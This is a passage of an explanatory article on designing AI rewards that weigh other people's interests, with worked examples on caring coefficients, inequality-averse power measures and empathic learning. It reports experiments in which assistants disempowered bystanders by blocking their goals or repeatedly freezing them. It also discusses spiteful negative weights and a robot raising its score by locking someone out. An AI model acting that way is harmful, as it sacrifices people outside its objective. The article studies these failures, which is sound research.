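| Common Area | 100% | 1 | 5 | 25 |

The agent chose Room 1, the closest, at $\alpha_2 = 1$, Room 2 at $\alpha_2 = 5$, and the Common Area at $\alpha_2 = 25$.

Alamdari and colleagues don't state the distances, but if the learned policies were optimal, the agent's choices put limits on them. At $\alpha_2 = 1$, Room 2 would have brought 0.4 points more than Room 1, so a detour of one step was enough to rule it out. At $\alpha_2 = 5$, Room 2 brought two points more and the agent went there, so it was at most two steps farther than Room 1. The Common Area would have brought one point more than Room 2, but the agent didn't choose it, so it was at least one step farther. At $\alpha_2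 = 25$, the Common Area brought five points more than Room 2 and the agent went there, so it was at most five steps farther. The paper describes the Common Area's storage place as far away and speaks of personal hardship, which was at most seven steps more than the most convenient choice.

The weight $\alpha_2$ gives to each agent's access is proportional to that agent's chance of coming next. When $\alpha_2$ is 25, access for agent E, who has a one-in-five chance, is worth five steps. If E's chance were one in fifty, access would be worth half a step, and the designer would have to raise $\alpha_2$ above 150 before the acting agent took a three-step detour for E.

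### Choosing the number

A coefficient of 1 has no special meaning in the mail room, because the reward there compares steps with probabilities. In Craft World it means equal concern only because both agents lose one point per step. If the designer recorded the other agent's value function in half-steps, every recorded loss would double, and the designer would have to halve $\alpha_2$ to get the same behaviour. Only the ratio of $\alpha_2$ to $\alpha_1$ matters, and it both converts one agent's units into another's and sets how much the other agent counts.

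There may be no common unit for comparing the rewards of a robot and a person, or of two people. Alamdari and colleagues call this a classic philosophical problem. They suggest that the coefficients could put rewards on one scale, but expect suitable values to be difficult to determine. The scale factor in attainable utility preservation avoids part of the problem. As Overman and Bayati explain, one natural choice for that factor is the total return the agent could still get on all of its auxiliary goals after doing nothing.

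A considerate robot could similarly count a student's loss as a share of what she could otherwise expect. The units would then cancel, provided the designer has defined the values as positive numbers with a meaningful zero. But a four-point loss would count as 40% for someone who could expect 10 points and only 10% for someone who could expect 40. Dividing by what a person could expect gives each point more weight for people who expect less, which the designer may or may not want.

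Choosing a behaviour may be easier than choosing a number. Because behaviour changes only at a few thresholds, a designer can train the agent at many values, as Alamdari and colleagues did, and pick from the few behaviours that result. However, the thresholds are specific to one map. Suppose returning the key took a detour of five steps instead of one, and everything else stayed the same. The threshold would be 5/90, or about 0.056, and an agent with $\alpha_2 = 0.05$, which returned the key on the original map, would no longer return it. As a further safeguard, the preprint suggests using software testing techniques to test the finished policy in simulations of varied environments.

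Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest weight at which the agent still does its own task. This rule suits a penalty for side effects better than a reward for helping. In Craft World, an agent can't leave until it has made its box, so it would do its task at any coefficient, and the rule would allow the wasteful deliveries.

A very high coefficient can also stop a robot from ever finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this won't happen if every step has a negative reward, rewards aren't discounted and the agent can always reach an end state. Waiting forever would then add up to an infinite penalty, which is larger than any finite penalty for the state of the kitchen. The proof needs $\alpha_1$ above zero, since otherwise waiting carries no penalty.

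With discounting, the protection has a limit even when $\alpha_1$ is 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that waits for ever loses only 100 points after discounting. If the best kitchen that the robot can leave is worth −10 to the next student, then at any $\alpha_2$ above 10 the robot gets a higher return by never leaving. The student then never gets into the kitchen, yet the student's score goes up, consistent with the proof about rising coefficients, because an episode that never ends never brings the −10.

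A designer can choose an acceptable rate of harm and adjust the weight to meet it, instead of fixing the weight in advance. Overman and Bayati do this for their overseers' penalty, raising the weight after each harmful outcome and lowering it after each harmless one. If the designer of the kitchen robot accepted one ruined dinner in twenty, the weight would rise by 0.95 of a small step after each ruined dinner and fall by 0.05 of that step after any other. It would stop drifting when, on average, one dinner in twenty was ruined. The designer doesn't have to convert units, but somebody has to report the ruined dinners, and the robot becomes more careful only after doing damage. Overman and Bayati say that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, so it would be a bad way to protect a student with a severe allergy.

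The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that nobody can include every goal and exception in a reward function and weight them all correctly (Quanta Magazine, *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem*, 2020). He proposes machines that have no goals of their own and try to satisfy people's preferences while remaining uncertain what those are. In the formula, such a machine has $\alpha_1 = 0$ and a wide set of possible value functions. That removes the question of how much the machine's own task should count, but it still has to weigh one person's preferences against another's.

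### Below zero

Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) describes people using a similar quantity, the "caring factor", which is the weight that one person's preferences give to another's wellbeing. Both the caring factor and the caring coefficient can be negative, but the coefficient is set by a designer. Alamdari and colleagues warn that somebody could use their method to make an agent deliberately reduce the wellbeing or agency of others.

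With $\alpha_2 = -0.5$, the robot would take an extra step whenever doing so delayed the student by more than two. This is close to what *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) calls spite, which is a preference, at least under some conditions, for frustrating other people's preferences as an end in itself. The proof that the score for others never falls as the coefficient rises didn't assume positive coefficients, so it also holds below zero. The agent's own return is highest at zero and falls as the coefficient becomes more negative, because the agent gives up reward to do harm.

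An indifferent agent and a spiteful one may be hard to tell apart in a test. In Craft World, the agent with $\alpha_2 = 0$ leaves with the key, which prevents the other agent from making a box. An agent with a slightly negative coefficient would have a reason to do the same. A tester could distinguish them by making the key slightly inconvenient to take, since the indifferent agent would then leave it behind.

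### When altruism makes things worse

Economists have studied what happens when members of a group care more about one another, and some of their conclusions conflict with the results above. Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argue that altruism often makes a person exploitable, and that relatives may respond in ways that leave everybody worse off.

A small example shows how the total can fall. Suppose a student can wash a greasy pan right after lunch in two steps. If she leaves it, the grease hardens, and the robot needs six steps to wash it in the evening. If neither washes it, she loses eight steps at dinner. A robot with $\alpha_2 = 0$ never washes her pan. If she knows this, she washes it herself, and together they spend two steps. A robot with $\alpha_2 = 1$ will wash the pan if she leaves it, because six is less than eight. If she knows that, she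 leaves it, and together they spend six steps.

A designer who took the student's habits as fixed would miss this. If she always leaves the pan, raising the coefficient from 0 to 1 reduces their combined total from eight steps to six, in line with the proof. Once she adapts, the same increase raises the total from two steps to six. The proof compares policies whose $x$ and $y$ stay the same as the coefficient changes, but these values change if other people adapt their behaviour to the coefficient.

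In this example the student still gains two steps. Bernheim and Stark's stronger claim, that everyone can lose, rests partly on what altruists do to protect themselves. An altruist may take undesirable actions to discourage later exploitation. For example, a parent might rush to spend savings so that a spendthrift child can't count on them. Bernheim and Stark add that altruists find agreements hard to enforce because they may be extremely reluctant to punish a betrayal. The central argument of Povey's doctoral thesis, *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism* (2011), is that altruism makes punishment less effective and so weakens the incentive to cooperate.

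Mutual concern can also do harm. Stark (1993), in *Nonmarket Transfers and Altruism*, finds that when two people come to care more about each other, they give each other more and have less to quarrel about, yet both may end up worse off. *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006) uses a simple game to show that people who care somewhat about others, but more about themselves, can achieve lower total welfare than purely selfish people. Their caring coefficients lie between 0 and 1, a range in which a single learner among agents with fixed policies can never lower the total below its level at 0.

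## How are several people weighed, and what happens to those left out?

In most of these rewards, the coefficient $\alpha_2$ covers everybody except the acting agent. To weigh people separately, Alamdari and colleagues number the agents from 1 to $n$, with the acting agent as agent 1, and give each its own coefficient $\alpha_i$. The acting agent still receives only $\alpha_1 r_1$ until its last step, which now brings

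$$\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\, V_j^{(i)}(s')$$

The symbols are the same as in the reward for agents who act at the same time, but value functions replace reward functions, so the inner sum is agent $i$'s expected return. The probabilities add up to one for each agent instead of for the whole set, so the score is a sum over people, not an average. A mess that delays two students by four steps each lowers it by eight. The outer sum includes the acting agent, so its own later visits to the kitchen can count too. In 2024, Alamdari and colleagues added that an index can stand for a subgroup, so a designer could give one coefficient to all the students with allergies.

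### A garden on the shortest path

Alamdari and colleagues tried this reward on a map where three agents walk, one after another, from the same corner to an exit. Each loses a point per step. The 2024 version calls agent 2 Alice and agent 3 Bob. The shortest path crosses Alice's garden, and she loses 20 points when somebody walks through it. The acting agent goes first and gives Bob the same weight as itself, with $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_3$ both at 1.

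With $\alpha_2 = 0$, the acting agent walked through the garden. With $\alpha_2 = 1$, it took the longer path around. With $\alpha_2 = 10$, it built a fence, which lost it 50 points and forced Bob to take the longer path as well.

To see where the behaviour changes, suppose that the way around takes four extra steps, that Bob always takes the shortest open path, and that Alice avoids her own flowers in any case. The table gives the points that each of them loses through the acting agent's choice and Bob's walk:

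| What the acting agent does | Acting agent | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks through the garden | 0 | −40 | 0 | −40 |
| Walks around it | −4 | −20 | 0 | −24 |
| Builds a fence and walks around | −54 | 0 | −4 | −58 |

Walking around spares Alice one trampling but not the second, because Bob still walks through. The acting agent loses four points by walking around and saves Alice 20, so it does this once $\alpha_2$ is above 1/5. The fence saves Alice another 20 points, but the agent and Bob lose 54 between them, so the agent builds it once $\alpha_2$ is above 2.7. Alamdari and colleagues chose three values of $\alpha_2$: one below 1/5, one between 1/5 and 2.7, and one above 2.7.

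Bob has the same weight as the acting agent throughout, but this doesn't protect him. At $\alpha_2 = 10$, Alice's 20 points count as 200, so Bob's four lost steps barely affect the decision. The fence also lowers the sum of the three returns from −24 to −58. Compared with walking around, building the fence always lowers the sum by 30 points plus the length of the detour, so at equal weights the agent wouldn't build it.

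That changes if more people use the path. Without a fence, Alice loses 20 points each time someone walks through after the acting agent. With a fence, the only loss is the walker's four extra steps. The fence therefore saves 16 points per later walker, so with four of them it is worth its 50 points even at equal weights. With Alice's coefficient unchanged, the agent will leave the garden open if the designer lists only Bob, but will build the fence if the designer lists the whole neighbourhood.

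Separate coefficients also make favouritism easy to program. Alamdari and colleagues warn in their preprint that the same techniques could systematise unfair decisions as well as fair ones.

### Sums, minimums and votes

A weighted sum takes no account of how gains and losses are spread. If both coefficients are 1, five steps saved for a student who is already comfortable make up for five steps lost by one who is struggling. The preprint offers an alternative that scores only the person who would be worst off:

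$$\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\, \min_i\; \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\, V_j^{(i)}(s')$$

Alamdari and colleagues took the idea from the maximin or "Rawlsian" rule of welfare economics, which ranks societies by the position of their worst-off member. The rule differs from the worst-case return described earlier, which took the minimum over every value function the designer thought possible. Suppose one student's return is equally likely to be −4 or −16, and another's is certain to be −12. The worst-case return is −16, but the worst-off person is the second student, whose −12 is lower than the first student's expected return of −10.

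The effect of a coefficient inside the minimum depends on the sign of the returns. When returns are negative, doubling a student's coefficient makes her look worse off, so the robot is more likely to attend to her. When returns are positive, it makes her look better off, so the robot is more likely to neglect her, and a coefficient of zero would fix the score at zero whatever the robot did. A designer who uses this rule with positive returns should probably set all the coefficients to 1.

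In 2024, Alamdari and colleagues suggested two further rules. One is the generalised Gini welfare function, which gives more weight to people with lower expected returns. The other uses a voting method to combine the value functions within a group.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are students who each need the only food mixer, and the robot can leave it in any of three places with equal effort. Each student's return is minus the number of steps they need to fetch it. The Gini rule gives the lowest return a weight of 3, the middle one 2 and the highest 1.

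| Where the mixer is | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Sum | Worst-off | Gini score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to Ana | −2 | −13 | −20 | −35 | −20 | −88 |
| On the middle shelf | −12 | −12 | −15 | −39 | −15 | −81 |
| By the door | −14 | −14 | −14 | −42 | −14 | −84 |

The sum is highest when the mixer is left next to Ana, because her ten saved steps outweigh what the others lose. The worst-off rule picks the door, where Cleo needs one step fewer than at the shelf and the other two need two more each. The Gini rule picks the shelf. It weights each return by its rank, so Cleo has the largest weight only while she is the worst off. With equal weights it would become the sum, and with all the weight on the lowest return it would become the worst-off rule.

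A majority vote also favours the shelf. Ben and Cleo prefer it to Ana's table, and Ana and Ben prefer it to the door.

### Why returns on different scales don't add up

Every column of scores in that table counts one of Ana's steps as equal to one of Cleo's. If the designer had recorded Cleo's returns in half-steps, they would be −40, −30 and −28. The sums would be −55, −54 and −56, and the robot would choose the shelf instead of Ana's table. If the designer had instead recorded only Ana's returns in half-steps, the worst-off student's return would be −20 next to Ana, −24 on the shelf and −28 by the door, so the worst-off rule would choose Ana's table instead of the door.

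Watching the students wouldn't reveal which scale is right, because someone who maximizes her reward behaves the same way if every reward is ten times as large. The designer has to assume a scale, and once the robot compares people, that assumption affects who gets the mixer.

The vote depends only on how each student ranks the three places, so it gives the same result on any scale. But it also ignores real differences in how much is at stake. It counts Ben's preference for the shelf over Ana's table the same as Ana's opposite preference, although his is worth one step to him and hers is worth ten to her.

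Heitzig and Potham avoid part of the problem by starting from capabilities, which are discounted probabilities and so always lie between 0 and 1. However much a student wants to use the mixer, her capability for using it can't exceed 1. They point out that this range prevents two problems with utilities. The same preferences fit many different utility functions, and a "utility monster" with unbounded utility could dominate everybody else.

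However, the designer's list of goals can bring back the problem of scale. If the designer gives Ana 100 possible goals and Ben 10, and both can attain all of theirs for certain and at once, Ana's power is 6.6 bits and Ben's is 3.3. A robot that favours the less powerful would help Ben, even though he can already attain every goal on his list. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that splitting some goals into more variants than others could distort the measure, or let somebody manipulate it. They suggest deriving the goals from the states of the world model instead.

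### One score for a whole population

Heitzig and Potham combine the powers of all the people in a set $\mathcal{H}$ into a single figure for the present moment:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_{h\in\mathcal{H}} 2^{-\xi\, I_h(s)}$$

Here $I_h(s)$ is person $h$'s power in bits, and $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi) sets how strongly the score penalises inequality. The term $2^{-\xi I}$ is large for people with little power and shrinks towards zero as their power grows. Three ways of dividing four bits between two people, with $\xi = 1$, give these results:

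| Powers in bits | Sum of the terms | Aggregate power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 and 3 | 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625 | 0.68 |
| 0 and 4 | 1 + 1/16 = 1.0625 | −0.09 |

An equal division scores highest. For small changes, the formula works like a weighted sum whose weights depend on the situation. At $\xi = 1$, a person's weight halves with every extra bit of power, so if two people have 1 and 3 bits, a small gain for the weaker person counts four times as much as the same gain for the stronger one.

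The function's shape comes from axioms, most of which carry over from the individual measure with people in place of goals. One difference is that adding an all-powerful person must change nothing, whereas the individual measure required this for adding an unreachable goal. As before, a delay that discounts everyone's capabilities equally must not change the ranking. With $\zeta = 2$, for example, a delay that halves every capability takes exactly two bits from everyone's power, so subtracting the same number from everyone's power must not change the ranking. Only a few kinds of function meet this requirement. Heitzig and Potham also require that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the score, which leaves $-2^{-\xi I}$ with $\xi$ above zero. The outer logarithm makes the score add up across unconnected activities when there is only one person.

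The parameter $\xi$ sets how strongly the formula penalizes inequality. When $\xi$ is close to zero, the formula ranks situations almost as a plain sum of bits would, so one person with 1 bit and another with 3 is about as good as two people with 2 bits each. As $\xi$ becomes very large, the largest term outweighs the rest, and the ranking approaches the worst-off rule's.

Aversion to inequality doesn't always lead to equal shares. Heitzig and Potham note that the robot will divide a resource equally if each unit adds the same number of bits, but may give one person everything if the resource is useful only in bulk. Suppose a camping stove has two parts, works only when complete, and gives its owner a choice of eight dishes. If two students have one part each, both have 0 bits and their terms add up to 2. If one student has both parts, the terms add up to 1 + 1/8. The robot prefers this lower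 total, although the other student gets nothing.

The formula doesn't distinguish between the same student having less power every evening and students taking turns. If Ana has 3 bits and Ben has 1 on Monday, aggregate power is 0.68, and it is 0.68 again on Tuesday whether they swap or Ana keeps her advantage. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that combines each person's power over time before combining people, which can favour taking turns, for example at $\xi = 2$. They chose to combine people first mainly for practical reasons, such as having a figure for humanity's power at each moment.

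### Losses that no gain can make up

Suppose Ana and Ben can each choose between two dishes, which gives them 1 bit each. At $\xi = 1$, their terms are 1/2 each and add up to 1. If the robot leaves Ben with a single dish, his term rises to 1. Ana's term stays positive however many dishes she gains, so the total is above 1 and the aggregate falls.

In this case, a loss can be too large to make up for even if it doesn't take someone's last choice. If both start with 16 dishes and Ben loses eight, his term rises from 1/16 to 1/8, which equals the sum of both terms before the loss. In general, when two people start with equal power, no gain for one can make up for a loss of $1/\xi$ bits or more by the other. Smaller losses can be made up for, and the gain needed depends on how much the other person already has. In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham calculated that, when people have many options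 and $\xi$ is 1, making up for one option taken from somebody requires giving at least two to a person who has equally many, or five to a person who has twice as many.

Their newer proof shows what happens with more beneficiaries. If one person falls from 1 bit to 0, then $k$ others who also had 1 bit each can't make up for it so long as

$$k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$$

Before the change, the $k+1$ terms add up to $(k+1)\,2^{-\xi}$, which is then at most 1. Afterwards, the victim's term is 1 and the others' terms are still positive.

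At $\xi = 1$, this protects a person only when a single other person benefits. Suppose three students can make two dishes each, so their terms add up to 1.5. If the robot takes Ben's choice away and this lets the other two make five dishes each, the sum falls to 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4. A lower sum means more aggregate power, so the robot would do it. To rule this out in a group of $N$ people who all have 1 bit, $\xi$ must be at least $\log_2 N$, which is 2 for four people and about 33 for eight billion. The protection is better when the others are already well off, because further gains change their terms less. If the others have 32 dishes each, at least 17 of them would have to gain to outweigh Ben's loss at $\xi = 1$.

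The axioms permit any $\xi$ above zero. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham recommended a value of at least 1 to protect a person's last bit, and used 1 in their simulation. Below 1, a gain to even one other person can outweigh the loss of that bit. At $\xi = 0.5$, for example, Ana going from two dishes to six makes up for Ben losing his last choice. Heitzig and Potham concede that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. For large groups, though, $\xi = 1$ looks too weak to secure any such right.

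### Disempowering a bystander

These rules help only people included in the reward. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang and colleagues studied an assistant that serves one user in a space she shares with a bystander. The user's caring coefficient is 1 and the bystander's is 0, as Alice's was when the acting agent walked through her garden.

Their measure is effective empowerment, the version without the maximum. They add up the bystander's empowerment at every step of an episode, with discounting, and call the total $J_B$. Bystander disempowerment is then the difference between two assistants in the same place with the same people:

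$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

Here $\pi_A$ is the assistant's learned policy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy, which in the experiments was to act at random. If $D_B$ is positive, the assistant has disempowered the bystander.

Yang and colleagues also prove when this must happen. They define a tradeoff action as one that raises the user's present and future empowerment, compared with the reference, and lowers the bystander's by at least some fixed amount. Closing off a passage is an example, if the user gains by it and the bystander loses places to go. If the assistant chooses such actions more often than the reference does, the bystander's losses from them accumulate. The assistant disempowers the bystander whenever these losses exceed everything the bystander might gain from the assistant's other behaviour. For example, if ten extra tradeoff actions each lose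 the bystander at least 0.2 bits, and the possible gains elsewhere total at most 1.5 bits, the bystander ends up at least half a bit down. This result follows almost directly from adding up gains and losses, and it doesn't predict how often tradeoff actions will be worth choosing. It does show that the assistant's choices, as well as the layout of the room, cause the disempowerment.

To find out how often this happens, Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts of walls and movable boxes on a five-by-five grid, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. The user and the bystander each took the shortest path to a goal square, and whenever one arrived, a new goal appeared elsewhere. In every layout, they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer her goal and help her reach it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the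 bystander, with standard errors.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% ± 5.0 | 49% ± 5.0 |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% ± 5.0 | 61% ± 4.9 |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% ± 4.6 | 58% ± 4.9 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% ± 4.4 | 96% ± 2.0 |

The two objectives gave statistically indistinguishable results in the first two rows and very different ones in the last two. The layouts were the same, so the difference must come from what the assistants had learned to do. Greater ability sometimes reduced harm. Among assistants that maximised the user's empowerment, the rate fell from 56% to 31% when they could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that such an assistant has more ways to help the user and is less likely to harm the bystander while doing so.

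### Blocked, boxed in and frozen

Yang and colleagues then looked at the layouts with the greatest disempowerment, which are worst cases rather than typical ones. An assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and couldn't pull them back. It then stood on the goal square for the rest of the episode while the bystander kept trying to get there. This happened only with the empowerment objective. An assistant that could also pull boxes built a narrow gap and stayed in it until the user came that way, though not in every training run.

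In the fourth condition, the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps at any time. In the layout Yang and colleagues examined, it did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user. They think that an assistant trying to infer the user's goal learns to treat the bystander's movements as noise, which it can remove by freezing the bystander. The empowerment objective already assumed that the bystander moved at random, so there was less to gain by stopping those movements. Neither explanation has been tested separately, but the gap between 96% and 27% is too large to be due to chance.

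The remaining case raises a doubt about the reference policy. The bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant, which could move any box, left it there because the user never needed that corner. Yang and colleagues describe this as disempowerment by omission. It counts as disempowerment because the reference is an assistant that moves boxes at random, which would eventually free the bystander. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, this one did not disempower the bystander. Whether failing to help is a harm therefore depends on the reference policy, much as it depended on the reference state for side effects.

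The measure is also rough. The program estimated a person's empowerment by varying her first action, letting everyone otherwise move at random, and recording where she stood after three steps. This captures existing obstacles better than it captures what the assistant would do next. The layouts also made a conflict easier to find, because the generator always hemmed the user in with boxes. The rates of 27% to 96% therefore show that disempowerment is common in small, crowded grids, but not how common it would be in offices or homes. Yang and colleagues present the grids as a controlled test, not a model of any real workplace.

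### Adding the bystander to the reward

The obvious remedy is to give the bystander a positive weight in the assistant's objective. In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues trained assistants to maximise the equally weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 new layouts in which a person had to pick up a key before entering the goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. With the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the other 48%.

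Across the 106 layouts, the joint assistant significantly raised the bystander's reward for reaching goals but significantly lowered the user's. In one layout that Yang and colleagues show in detail, the user did worse with the joint assistant than with one that served only her, but both people did better with it than with one that acted at random.

Some such loss was to be expected, since the proof about rising coefficients shows that an assistant that finds its best policy can't raise the user's empowerment by giving weight to the bystander's. But the proof covers only the quantities in the objective, and Yang and colleagues measured the loss in goals reached. The unchanged 48% may be layouts where no better compromise existed at equal weights, or where the training didn't find one.

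A plain sum of bits can also permit the harm it was meant to prevent. Suppose the user and the bystander have 1 bit each, and freezing the bystander would leave the user with 3 bits and the bystander with 0. The sum would rise from 2 to 3, so the joint assistant would freeze the bystander. Heitzig and Potham's formula with $\xi = 1$ would fall from 0 to −0.17, so an assistant using it would not. Yang and colleagues tested only the sum, and comparing it with Heitzig and Potham's formula on the same layouts would be an easy next experiment.

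### Who should be counted

If a designer forgets someone, a weighted sum in effect gives that person a weight of zero. In Heitzig and Potham's formula, a missing person contributes nothing, just as an infinitely powerful person would. Leaving a student out therefore has the same effect on the robot as assuming that nothing it does could ever limit her.

Counting everyone who might be affected is hard even in principle. In their 2021 preprint, Alamdari and colleagues included climate and waterways among the "others" whose future the agent should consider, but in 2022 they wrote mostly about humans. Heitzig and Potham expect disputes in large settings over who counts as human and over population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Their own formula illustrates the problem, because each added person lowers the aggregate, however well off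 she is, unless her power is infinite. At $\xi = 1$, one student with 2 bits gives an aggregate of 2, two such students give 1, and four give 0.

This does no harm while the set of people stays fixed, as it does in their model. But if the designer lets the robot count only whoever is in the kitchen at the moment, the robot could raise the score by locking somebody out, because her term would disappear. If she stayed on the list, she would count as a person with almost no power, and the score would drop sharply. The list should therefore not depend on anything the robot can influence.

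It is also unclear whether a personal assistant should give the bystander as much weight as the user. Yang and colleagues write that there is "no ground truth as to who to prioritize". They think an assistant that gives up some of its user's reward to protect a bystander might be better aligned with society's values, but they leave the question open because the answer depends on whose interests the assistant should serve. Equal weights become harder to apply as the number of bystanders grows, because the assistant has to know what actions each of them can take.

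One compromise is to account for bystanders through a limit on the robot's actions instead of through its objective. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot could assist its current user freely, so long as its actions aren't expected to reduce aggregate human power in the long run. Suppose Ana is the user and can make eight dishes, while Ben can make four. At $\xi = 1$, and looking only at the present, the robot could reduce the number Ben can make to three if this let Ana make at least 24. Ben might reasonably object, since the limit protects aggregate power rather than his own. Protecting each bystander separately would require a limit for each one, and the designer would again have to know who they are.

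## How can a reward for caring about others go wrong?

A designer who has listed everyone affected must still estimate what those people want, what they can do and what they know. Alamdari and colleagues warn that if the distribution over value functions is inaccurate, their method may reward behaviour that fails to accommodate others or even harms them. Even if the estimates are accurate, the agent may find a way to get a high reward that nobody intended.

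### Estimating what others need

Suppose the robot has cleaned once after cooking with peanuts, and a second step would finish the disinfection. Without that step, a visitor with an allergy would lose 20 points and anyone else would lose nothing. If the robot estimates the chance of an allergy as $p$, the step saves the next visitor $20p$ points on average. At $\alpha_2 = 1$, the robot disinfects only if $20p$ is more than 1, that is, if $p$ is above 5%.

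If 10% of visitors have an allergy but the designer estimates 2%, the robot keeps one point each evening and the next visitor loses two on average. Overestimating does less damage, since with a true rate of 1% and an estimate of 10%, the robot gives up one point to save the next visitor an average of 0.2. An unsure designer could raise $\alpha_2$ to 5, which lowers the threshold to 1%, but the robot would then also do every other favour that benefits others by at least a fifth of the reward it gives up.

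Alamdari and colleagues suggest making these estimates by watching the environment, running simulations or crowdsourcing, but each method has gaps. Watching may take a long time. If one student in ten has an allergy, there is a 12% chance that none of the first twenty visitors has one. A student with a severe allergy may also avoid the kitchen because people cook with peanuts there, and watching would then never reveal her. A survey could find her if it reached people who don't use the kitchen. She could easily report the allergy, but would find it harder to say that it was worth 20 steps.

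*Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, a 2022 workshop paper by Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, describes how simulation might work. The robot starts with a distribution over reward functions, which describe what a person might want. It draws one, learns a policy that does well on it, and estimates what each state would be worth to somebody following that policy. Repeating this many times gives a set of value functions. The designer still has to guess a distribution, but over reward functions instead of value functions, which may be easier. The method also assumes that the person can take the same actions as the robot, which was false in the salt test, where the next cook couldn't reach as high.

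### Imagining itself in the other's place

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, try to do without information about other people's rewards. Their agent learns an ordinary function $Q(s,a)$, the return it expects for itself after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each action, it also constructs an imaginary state in which it and the other agent have swapped places, and uses its own $Q$ to estimate how well it would do there. A second function, $Q_{\text{emp}}$, learns to match a weighted average of the two:

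$$\beta\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big] + (1-\beta)\,\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s'_{\text{swap}},a')$$

The agent then takes the action with the highest $Q_{\text{emp}}$. The weight $\beta$ sets how selfish the agent is. At $\beta = 1$ the method reduces to ordinary Q-learning, and at $\beta = 0$ the agent considers only its estimate of the other agent's return. The ratio $(1-\beta)/\beta$ acts as the caring coefficient, so $\beta = 0.5$ means equal concern and $\beta = 0.25$ gives the other agent's return three times the weight of the agent's own.

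In one experiment, a robot shared a grid with a cat that moved at random. When they collided, the one that had been above or to the right harmed the other. A harmed robot could not continue, and a harmed cat left the grid. The robot earned one point for every step it survived, up to 500. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often, but they learned more slowly and survived less well during training, because a robot that harms the cat removes the only danger to itself. They did eventually learn to survive without harming the cat. A robot with a penalty of 100 points for harming the cat also learned not to harm it, but someone had to specify that penalty, whereas the less selfish robots generalised from their own injuries.

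In the other experiment, a robot and a randomly moving person collected nine batteries. The first battery each collected was worth 1 point, the second 0.9, the third 0.8, and so on. The division was most equal at $\beta = 0.5$. The robot hoarded batteries at $\beta = 1$ and ended up with fewer than the person at $\beta = 0.25$.

Both experiments suit the method because the other agent has much the same interests as the robot. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may earn reward for plugging itself into a wall socket but a cat doesn't, and that two people may disagree about whether a food is disgusting. If the next cook had an allergy, a robot without allergies that imagined itself in the cook's place would find nothing wrong with a half-cleaned kitchen. The method therefore fails in the same cases as the baseline that considered only the acting agent's own later tasks.

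The formula also undervalues favours that take several steps, however similar the agents are. Both terms use the ordinary $Q$, so they are calculated as if the robot will act selfishly after its current action. Suppose the person needs a battery from a shelf three steps away. The robot's first step towards the shelf helps her only if the robot goes on to fetch the battery, so the formula gives it no reason to take that step. Alamdari and colleagues instead add others' prospects to the reward itself, so the value of the first step includes the benefit of the completed favour.

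The swapping also relied on a hand-written program that had access to the cat's location even when the robot couldn't see it. To handle differences between agents, Bussmann and colleagues suggest letting the other agent signal when something has hurt it, and combining empathy with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent wants from its behaviour. *EMOTE* (2023) takes the second approach. Its learner infers the other agent's rewards from its behaviour, then trains on a weighted average of those rewards and its own. In one test world, the learner can press a button to open a door for the other agent, but loses some reward by doing so. In another, it can gain reward by pressing a button that harms the other agent. The method still models the other agent through the learner's own value function, so it works best when the two are alike.

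An observer can also misread behaviour. A student who opens the right-hand cupboard may want what is in there, or she may be looking for the plates and be wrong about where they are.

### Changing what people know

The value functions described so far assume, in effect, that the next person can see the state of the kitchen. If she can't, the robot may harm her by changing what she knows or believes. Klassen and colleagues call such an unintended change an epistemic side effect. It may be a false belief (she thinks the plates are where she left them), ignorance (she has no idea where they are), or a true belief that leads to harm. In their example of the last, Bob wrongly thinks the mall is closed. His virtual assistant tells him it is open, and he goes there and catches an infection.

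A value function of the form $V(s)$ can't represent these cases. Two kitchens may have the plates in the same cupboard, but the next student will find them sooner if she saw the robot put them there. Klassen and colleagues therefore use a function $V(h,s)$, where $h$ is the history of what she has observed. The history determines what she will do, and the state determines what will happen when she does it. The robot's last reward becomes

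$$\alpha_1\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2\, \mathbb{E}_{V\sim P}\big[V(h,s')\big]$$

They tested this reward in another small kitchen, with cooking utensils in a corner cupboard and dishes in a cupboard on the right. The robot needed both for its meal and could put them away in either place. The person who came next couldn't see inside closed cupboards, hadn't watched the robot, and expected everything to be where it had been. The table gives the points that she lost through the robot's behaviour in five cases:

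| The next person's situation | Robot with task reward only | Robot that assumes she sees everything | Robot that allows for what she can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants dishes, will search both cupboards | 7 | 0 | 0 |
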